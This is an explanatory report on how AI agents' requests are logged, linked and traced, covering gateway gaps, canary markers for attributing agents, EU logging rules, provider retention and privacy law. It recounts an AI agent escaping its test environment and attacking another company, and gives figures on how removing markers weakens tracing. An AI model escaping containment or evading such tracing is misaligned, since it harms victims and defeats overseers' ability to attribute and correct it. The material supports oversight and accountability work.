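| Creator and source of shared files | Where did a false claim come from? | Deployer |

If the tool service returns the transaction number to the agent, the number appears in both logs, and an investigator can join them without comparing times or descriptions. The deployer may never receive the number if the request times out. The harness can avoid this problem by generating its own ID and sending it with the command.

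Logged permissions need timestamps because permissions can change during a task. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, the company realizes it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. If the log contained only the original limit, the purchase would look authorized.

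### The gateway that missed 98.7% of requests

A company may try to collect most of these fields at its gateway, since one proxy can cover many agents. Hou and colleagues tested how much a gateway captures in practice. Their software compared gateway records with the transcripts that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw saved over 93 days of work on 23 projects.

The transcripts contained 51 sessions and 6,775 requests. The gateway recorded 91 of those requests and missed the other 6,684, or 98.7%.

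The requests were missing because of how the agents signed in. Developers can connect a coding agent with an API key, which is billed per request, or with a subscription. The company's gateway captured only requests made with a key, and nearly all the work ran on subscriptions, a common default for Claude Code and Codex. The model providers had to receive every request in order to answer it, so in this respect their record was far more complete than the gateway's.

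The percentage is weak evidence about other companies. It comes from one small group that spent $552 on its agents, and it mostly reflects how often that group used subscriptions. A company that required API keys for everything might miss almost nothing. The sample is also smaller than the number of requests suggests, because requests in a session usually share a sign-in method. The sessions averaged 133 requests, so if one average session had used a key instead of a subscription, the gateway's count would have risen from 91 to 224. The study does show that a gateway can miss nearly everything without any sign of a fault.

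Transcripts have gaps too. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, gateway records show which fallback models the gateway tried, while transcripts show which session a request belonged to. Neither source records whether anyone accepted the resulting code. An abandoned session may look the same as one whose result hasn't appeared yet. An agent that saved no transcript and used a subscription would be missing from the study, because the transcripts served as the baseline.

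### Tracing an agent from the outside

All of these logs are of little use to someone who doesn't know whose agent they are dealing with. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

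Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use this case to illustrate a general gap. The victim sees what an agent does but not the account behind it. The provider sees the account but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. Their protocol connects the two sides with markers, which they call canaries:

1. An investigator places markers in something the agent will read, such as a reply to its message or a page it is likely to visit.
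2. The investigator notes when the agent read them and sends the markers, with a narrow time window, to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts the markers in each.
4. The provider ranks the sessions that contain enough markers. It can then warn or suspend the account itself, or return the candidates to the investigator.

The simplest marker is a random code, such as an invented reference number in a support message. Codes worked almost perfectly when nothing altered the agent's input. In the tests, the provider's search found every code the researchers had put into conversations and web servers' responses. But ordinary software can lose a code before it reaches the model, for example by summarizing a web page or mistranscribing a phone call. When a language model first extracted the text of web pages, the best-placed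 visible codes still reached the agent more than 60% of the time.

Chocron and colleagues also use properties of meaning and style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a page, so that sessions can still be matched after such changes. Many unrelated sessions contain an angry caller, so one property isn't enough to identify anyone. The investigator therefore draws several properties at random from a long list and keeps the choice secret. A session matches if a classifier finds enough of them in it.

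The table shows the results with five properties per test. In the "hacking exercises", an agent had to break into a website built for practice.

| Setting | Properties required | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched | Marked cases found after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% |

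These false match rates are too high for a match alone to identify an account. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false candidates alongside the true one. Requiring six of nine properties to match lowered the rate to 0.2%, or 20 false candidates, but the method then found only 79% of marked conversations.

A second round with newly drawn properties could help more. If errors in the two rounds were independent, about two of the 10,000 unrelated conversations would match both times, and the true one would have a 93% chance of matching both times. But the errors may well be related, since a long conversation has more chances to match any set of properties. The investigator would also have to reach the agent twice.

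When operators tried to remove the properties, recovery fell to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for hacking exercises and 19.2% for conversations. In separate tests with more properties, removing them also deprived the agents of useful information and made them worse at the hacking exercises. The protocol therefore seems most dependable for agents whose operators aren't trying to hide, such as a badly configured shopping agent that overloads a website.

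None of the tests used a real provider's logs, and the conversations were synthetic. The false match rate for hacking exercises comes from 150 unmarked sessions, so a single match changes it by 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the markers easier to find.

A correct match identifies the session that read the marker, but that session may belong to a subagent. If A2 had read a marked page in the payment-software example, the provider would find the session with A1 to A3 and would still have to connect it to the main session. The account may also belong to a reseller, or to a company whose key someone has stolen, rather than to whoever ran the agent.

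The same search could reveal who is reading about a subject. For example, someone could place a marker on a page about a labor dispute and ask providers which users' agents had visited it. Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from authorized parties with a legitimate reason, limit how many each can make, and keep a record for auditors. The search would run inside the provider, so the investigator would not see the content of unrelated sessions. Any action against an account would first require a review by the provider's abuse team or a legal process. The tests did not cover these proposed safeguards, which depend on an honest provider and leave open who decides which reasons are legitimate.

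### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, as adopted in 2024, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The system's provider (Article 19) and deployer (Article 26) must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

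The Act's terms differ from those used here. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If a software firm builds a recruitment agent on Claude and sells it to an employer, the firm is the provider of that system and the employer is the deployer. Anthropic supplies the general-purpose model, for which the Act has separate rules.

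Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended use, not on how capable it is or how many things it can do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. Upgrading a web shop's payment software doesn't resemble any of these, so the logging duties probably would not apply to the agent in the example. They could apply if the shop adapted the same agent to screen job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties.

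As of December 2026, the duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for the listed high-risk uses will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. At that point the EU had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

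A log that complies with the EU AI Act might still lack much of what an investigator needs. Article 12 lists specific fields, such as the time of each use and the people who checked the result, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it states the purposes of the logs but not their fields, so it does not expressly require parent IDs or transaction numbers. The duties to keep logs also cover only those under a company's control, so a deployer doesn't have to obtain a payment company's record of what happened.

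### Central collection or local logs

Somebody still has to combine the separate logs. One option is to copy them all to a central store as the agents work. An investigator can then search everything at once, and a company can't quietly delete its part after an incident. The investigator can also find patterns that no participant sees alone, such as many companies' agents raising prices together. But a central store also puts source code, passwords and business plans in one place.

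Alternatively, each party can keep its own log and disclose the relevant part when something goes wrong. Hou and colleagues' software works partly this way, since it merges gateway records and transcripts on the developer's computer and sends no prompts elsewhere. Chan and colleagues suggest that users or their representatives could control the data, and that outsiders might have to give a compelling reason to see particular records. If customers complained that the shop had charged them twice, an investigator could ask each party for only that day's records of run "shop-42".

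This works only if all the parties recorded the run ID, or something else that connects their logs, and kept the records long enough. The logs can't help anyone stop an incident if nobody examines them until afterward.

Another problem with local logs is that the party keeping them may be the one at fault. Reid and colleagues propose that each organization sign the records of its own agents' actions, and that a shared log reveal any later change. One common way to detect changes is to include in every entry a hash of the previous entry and regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. If the organization later edits an old entry, that entry's hash and all later ones change and no longer match those the outside party holds. The outside party needs only a few bytes at a time and never sees the log's content.

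A signature or a hash can't show that an entry was true when the company wrote it, or that the company recorded everything. To check either, an investigator needs another party's log. If the payment company recorded a switch at 10:05 and the shop's log contains no such command, one of the two logs is wrong or incomplete.

For most agents, signed local logs with shared IDs seem the better default, because they allow an investigation without exposing everyone's work in advance. Central collection is easier to justify when harm is visible only in the combined records of many parties. Chan and colleagues cite a precedent from financial markets, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

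## Privacy, confidentiality and competition

The logs and labels that help an investigator also let a provider learn much more about its customers. One request might show that somebody wants help with a tax form, while a month of linked requests could show roughly where they live, what they earn, when they sleep and which illness they have been reading about.

Linking requests can also identify people who never gave their name. Suppose a provider's services reach a million people, and one request reveals that the writer lives in a town where 1% of them live. Another request mentions a profession that one person in 500 has, and a third mentions a hobby that one in 200 has. If the details are independent, only one person in 10 million would have all three, so the writer is probably the only match among the million. Any one of these requests alone would have left at least 2,000 candidates.

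A company's sequence of requests reveals how its agent works. In the payment-software example, M1 by itself contains the deployer's instructions and tool definitions. The linked requests also show that the deployer gives old test results to a subagent, that its summaries keep certain information after compaction, and that some other system reviews the code. Over many runs, the provider could learn which steps fail, how often people intervene, and which features the shop plans to launch.

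### Identifying people from what they write

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested how well language models can find the person behind a pseudonymous account. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

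The agent also identified people from conversations with an AI. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews in which its model asked 125 scientists about their work. The researchers tested the agent on 33 interviews that mentioned past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of these identifications correct, although they couldn't fully verify them.

A larger experiment matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. An embedding search picked the 100 closest accounts for each profile, and language models then chose one or abstained. At a threshold where 99% of the answers were correct, this method found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method that used structured details such as job titles and cities.

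In a test with Reddit users, researchers split each person's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them again. At 90% precision, they found 3.1% of the matches for people who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more. Linking more API requests to one person's record could similarly make that person easier to recognize.

These figures may overstate the risk for API traffic. People who publish their LinkedIn address aren't trying to hide, everyone in the matching tests had a true match to find, and many agents' requests consist mostly of code. But agents also read emails, calendars and private files that people wouldn't normally post on a forum. The provider usually already knows the deployer, its direct customer, so the people most exposed are the deployer's end users and anyone mentioned in their files.

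### When the provider links the wrong person

The 25 people whom the agent wrongly named would be harmed if somebody acted on the result. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If a provider banned 10,000 linked accounts and 99% of the links were correct, 100 of those accounts would belong to other people.

Customers have some means of appeal. OpenAI may tell users the reasons for a decision, and reverses it if an appeal succeeds. API customers who lose access to its cybersecurity models for seven days can contact support if they can't wait, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Google may contact customers or limit their usage before a suspension or closure, and sends an appeal link if it contacts them about either one, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

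An appeal is hard to write without knowing what the provider found. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a company suspects that someone else misused one of its API keys and reports that OpenAI rejected its appeal without explaining what it had detected. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* describes a reply that didn't identify the prompt that was flagged or the rule it allegedly broke. Both posts give only the customer's side. Providers have a reason to withhold details, because details could help real offenders avoid detection. But a provider could give the time, the key and the general type of activity without revealing much about its methods, and this would help a company find out whether someone had stolen a key.

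OpenAI gives deployers more information when it suspects that an agent has departed from its instructions. *Misalignment monitoring* describes alerts that contain the IDs of the request and response, so the deployer can look up both in its own log. OpenAI warns that a flag doesn't establish a violation. The alert may not include a reason, and there is no general way to resume a conversation that the system has stopped.

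### What providers keep

The table shows the main terms for API customers as of December 2026. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider agrees not to keep prompts or responses after processing them, with some exceptions.

| Arrangement | Content kept | What the provider can link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days | Any requests in that period |
| OpenAI, ZDR | None, apart from legal exceptions | Counts of suspicious requests, but not their text |
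| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled requests, in the customer's storage for 30 days | Related requests, through automated systems |
| Anthropic, most models | Up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Any requests in that period, and flagged ones for longer |
| Anthropic, most capable models | At least 30 days | Requests across sessions and accounts |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | Any requests in that period |
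| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Suspicious prompts only |
| Google Cloud, Google's "frontier" models | Up to 30 days, in the customer's environment | Text fragments and usage patterns |
| Google Cloud, advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Patterns in the full log |

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention (ZDR). Until 2026, the safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. The consultancy Convective explains the mechanism in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. When a classifier flags an interaction, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes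 them to the customer's cloud storage. OpenAI keeps an index and sees the category and severity of any alert. The rollout began on September 22.

OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for specific customers, after written notice. It may then keep the content in encrypted form and exclude it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

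Anthropic normally deletes API content within 30 days but keeps flagged content for up to two years and classification scores for up to seven years, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Its *API and data retention* describes a stricter default, in which Anthropic keeps conversation content only for its most capable models, so customers should check which terms their contract follows. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

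In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR) for older ones. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt. Anthropic's *Covered Models* list now includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

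Many regulated companies found this rule hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative, which the company is introducing in phases. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of this data and sends any flags to the customer's staff. In the meantime, eligible customers can use ZDR with the Fable models for internal applications.

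Google's terms depend on the product and the contract. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, Google logs prompts only after a classifier finds something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For models it designates as "frontier", it may log everything, analyze usage patterns and create "anonymized shingles". Shingles are usually short, overlapping pieces of text, which a program can compare to find near-copies. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes separate exceptions for some services, such as a log of search queries that Google keeps for up to three days.

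OpenAI and Anthropic have similar designs, in which the customer holds the content and the provider's software reads it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that keeping data from employees is different from keeping it from a company's systems, and criticizes both companies for not publishing an independent audit. It also raises the question of whether someone suing an AI company could obtain logs on a customer's servers. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this didn't affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers, because it had never kept their data.

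### What European data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It would protect a developer whose name appears in a folder path, but not the web shop as a company. For ordinary API work, the provider usually acts as a "processor", which handles data on its customer's instructions. Under Article 28, a processor that chooses its own purpose for using the data becomes a "controller" for that purpose and takes on more duties. A provider that searches many customers' traffic for campaigns is probably a controller, since none of those customers asked it to.

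The GDPR doesn't forbid such a search. The provider could rely on its legitimate interests, and the regulation's introductory text mentions fraud prevention and network security as examples. But the provider would have to show that the processing is necessary and that people's rights don't outweigh those interests.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to collect data for specific purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways. If a provider links requests to find stolen keys, it can't simply use the same records to plan its next agent. Google limits its abuse logs for frontier models to ensuring safe use and compliance with the customer's agreement. Anthropic allows more uses. Where the contract permits, it may anonymize a customer's data for research or statistics and keep it longer. Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but the results on re-identification show that text can be hard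 to anonymize.

The GDPR's minimization rule allows the provider to use only the data that its purpose requires. Hashes are enough to join most requests in a session, so joining requests would not by itself justify keeping their text. The provider needs either the text or embeddings derived from it to find a campaign whose requests share a goal but no wording. The GDPR sets no maximum retention period in days. A provider would have to justify keeping data for 30, 55 or 90 days by how long the misuse takes to become visible.

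Linking requests can also create sensitive information. Requests about a clinic, a diet and a drug might together reveal an illness that none of them mentions. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal such details can fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, which has stricter rules and no general exception for legitimate interests. It is unsettled how far this applies to logs that a provider searches only for misuse.

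Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a linkage score, for example if software concludes that a freelancer's account belongs to a banned user and losing the account costs the freelancer most of their income. A reviewer who accepts every score would add little protection. Automated decisions are lawful in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but the person must then be able to get human review and contest the result. No court appears to have applied these rules to linked API accounts.

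### What each protection hides and costs

A provider can store a hash of each prompt and delete the text. Someone reading the hashes can't see what a customer wrote, but can still tell when two customers sent the same document. Hashing protects short values much less, because someone can hash every possible value and look for matches. At a billion attempts per second, trying every ten-digit phone number would take ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into each hash stops outsiders from doing this, but the company that holds the key still can.

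Detection is less reliable when the wording changes. In the payment-software example, hashes found six of the seven links between consecutive requests but missed the one broken by compaction. They would also miss a campaign that asks for the same thing in different words. Shingles tolerate small edits better than hashes of long blocks, but they reveal more about which passages customers have in common.

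Deleting content soon after it is received limits what a thief, a court or a curious employee can obtain, but it can also prevent a provider from reconstructing slow campaigns. If a campaign sends requests at random times over 90 days, the chance that any given two fall within 30 days of each other is 1 − (60/90)², or 56%. With seven days' retention, the chance that they fall within the retention period is 1 − (83/90)², or 15%. A provider loses less if it keeps classifier scores or other small records after deleting the text, but those records then need protection too. Deletion can also hurt someone who appeals late, because the ordinary requests that would have explained a suspicious one may be gone.

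Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, shows analysts groups of similar conversations instead of individual ones. Claude first summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio then clusters the summaries, and Claude describes each cluster. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

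This works well for learning what people use a model for, but less well for finding small campaigns. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a campaign with ten would either disappear from the results or be grouped with honest work in a larger cluster. Clusters also don't show the order of an agent's steps. Still, Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced search engine spam, even though no single conversation looked like a violation. To ban those accounts, it had to trace the cluster back to them, which removed their privacy protection.

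Under **staged access**, software reads everything, and people see only what it flags. For its most capable models, Anthropic allows a small group of approved reviewers to read flagged conversations and records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. This approach protects customers less when the software raises more false alarms. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' clustering monitor would send reviewers 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. A second automated check that cleared 90% of these would reduce the number to 1,470, but it would probably clear some harmful conversations too.

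The newer systems from OpenAI and Anthropic let the customer's own staff read the content. This works well when someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the misuse. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The provider may then have only an alert's category and severity, which might not be enough to distinguish a security test from an attack. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

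Customer-held storage probably also makes it harder to link different customers, since their content is stored in separate places under separate keys. A provider can compare signals derived from that content, but these contain less detail than the text.

**Private matching.** Two companies can find out which entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one well-known method, company A has an entry x and a secret number a, while company B has an entry y and a secret number b. H turns an entry into a number, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime:

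```
A sends H(x)^a      B returns (H(x)^a)^b = H(x)^(ab)
B sends H(y)^b      A computes (H(y)^b)^a = H(y)^(ab)
If x = y, A sees the same result twice.
```

In the payment-software example, both providers could enter their run IDs. The first would learn that the second had also received requests from run "shop-42", but would not see those requests or the second provider's other run IDs. The method finds only exact matches, so it misses reworded prompts and runs that use a different label with each provider. One company could also add guesses to its list to find out whether a rival serves a particular customer, so the companies would need rules about what each may submit.

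### Providers that compete with their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own agents as well as the models that other companies' agents use. Codex and Claude Code compete with independent coding tools, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across a person's apps. A start-up with an agent for office work may therefore be sending its instructions, tool designs and record of failures to a competitor.

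The best-known disputes so far have been about access to models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut much of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude while OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. That August, Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code in breach of Anthropic's terms, which bar customers from building competing services. No public case appears to show a provider using its logs to copy a customer's agent, but outsiders would find such copying very hard to prove.

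Deployers using a provider's API are in a similar position to sellers on Amazon's marketplace, since both have to reveal their business to a company that may compete with them. The European Commission investigated whether Amazon used independent sellers' private data to help its own retail business. In 2022, Amazon made a binding commitment to stop using the data for that purpose, and the Commission closed the case without finding an infringement.

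In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack, and could raise the cost of switching for AI developers. The report identified risks to competition but did not find that anyone had broken the law. It concerned cloud companies and model developers, so it supports the worry about API customers only by analogy.

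A cloud platform that hosts a developer's models may also compete with that developer. Google, for example, sells its own models and normally logs the prompts and responses when a company uses Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or certain GPT models through Google Cloud. Google may use these logs only to monitor for abuse and doesn't train on them.

Providers can respond to these worries by separating their safety teams from their product teams. Product staff would have no access to linked records, and the system would log every search. An outside auditor could check those logs, and contracts could impose penalties for misuse. These measures are a good defense against deliberate copying by individual employees, but a weaker one against executives who oversee both teams or summaries that reveal which kinds of agent are becoming popular. A promise not to train on customer data is also not enough,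 because an engineer can read a workflow and copy it.

### The cost of switching

A label such as a run ID is easy to send, but deployers could become dependent on a provider's own format. They would have to rewrite part of their harness to switch providers, which would be harder for small companies than for large ones. An open standard would remove most of that work.

Hosted agents link a customer's requests more strongly, but they may require the customer to accept more data retention. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention (ZDR) for its hosted agent service or its stored conversations, so a customer that wants provider-issued links between its requests must let OpenAI store more of its work.

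Monitoring can also tie customers to a provider. OpenAI can automatically stop a suspicious conversation only when the requests use its own features for preserving reasoning, keeping a connection open or compacting the context. For other requests to its newer interface, it can send an alert, and the system doesn't cover the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI has to recognize a conversation's next request before it can block it. As a result, a deployer that manages its own history, partly so that it can switch providers, gets weaker protection. If the API accepted a standard session ID for linking requests, the deployer could get stronger protection and still be able to switch.

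### Sharing signals between rivals

A campaign that uses several providers is easier to find if they share what they know, but competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. Sharing a network address used in an attack is unlikely to cause problems, but sharing a list of large customers, with how much each one uses and what it is building, could help competitors divide the market or set prices.

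In a 2014 statement, the US Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they distinguished technical information from prices, output and business plans. A 2015 law added an explicit but temporary antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat indicators. Stolen credentials fit well into the category of cyber threat information. Evidence that an account is training a competing model is a harder case, because a provider that shares it is also protecting its own product.

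Sharing a blacklist would be riskier than sharing evidence. If three providers agreed to reject anyone whom one of them had banned, a single mistaken attribution could shut a company out of most leading models. The agreement could also look like a joint boycott of a competitor. It would be safer for each provider to receive the technical evidence, check it against its own records and decide for itself.

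Agreeing on a common retention period could also limit competition. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' approaches, and they clearly now compete on privacy. If providers jointly adopted a 30-day minimum, customers could no longer choose one that keeps data for less time. A government rule made after public consultation would avoid a private deal between rivals, but it would still remove that choice.

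### The case for linking

Linking requests helps customers as well as the public. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behavior. A company whose key has leaked would want to know that an unfamiliar agent had started using it. After an incident, a linked record can also show which of its agents caused the damage, so the company doesn't have to shut them all down.

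A provider that doesn't link requests still runs classifiers on each one, though some privacy objections assume there would be no monitoring. The provider may also react more strictly when it can't see the context. OpenAI applies additional request-level blocks to ZDR customers on its cybersecurity models. A security team's request for a working attack on its own test server might look dangerous on its own but harmless alongside the rest of the audit. For such a team, more linking could mean fewer refusals.

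Linking can also make enforcement fairer. When a deployer sends end-user identifiers, OpenAI can suspend one person's access to these models, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole organization's. A reseller's honest customers would then get much the same treatment as customers who buy directly. But this benefit depends on accurate links, and anyone the provider confuses with someone else is worse off than before. A sensible safeguard would be to let an inferred link start an investigation but require separate evidence, such as payment records, before a ban.

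The strongest objection may be that customers must place a great deal of trust in even a careful provider. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the 30-day rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, refused to test the model because testing would have exposed its private questions. The article adds that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt similar rules. Storage under the customer's control answers part of this objection, and an independent audit of what the provider's software does with the data would answer more.
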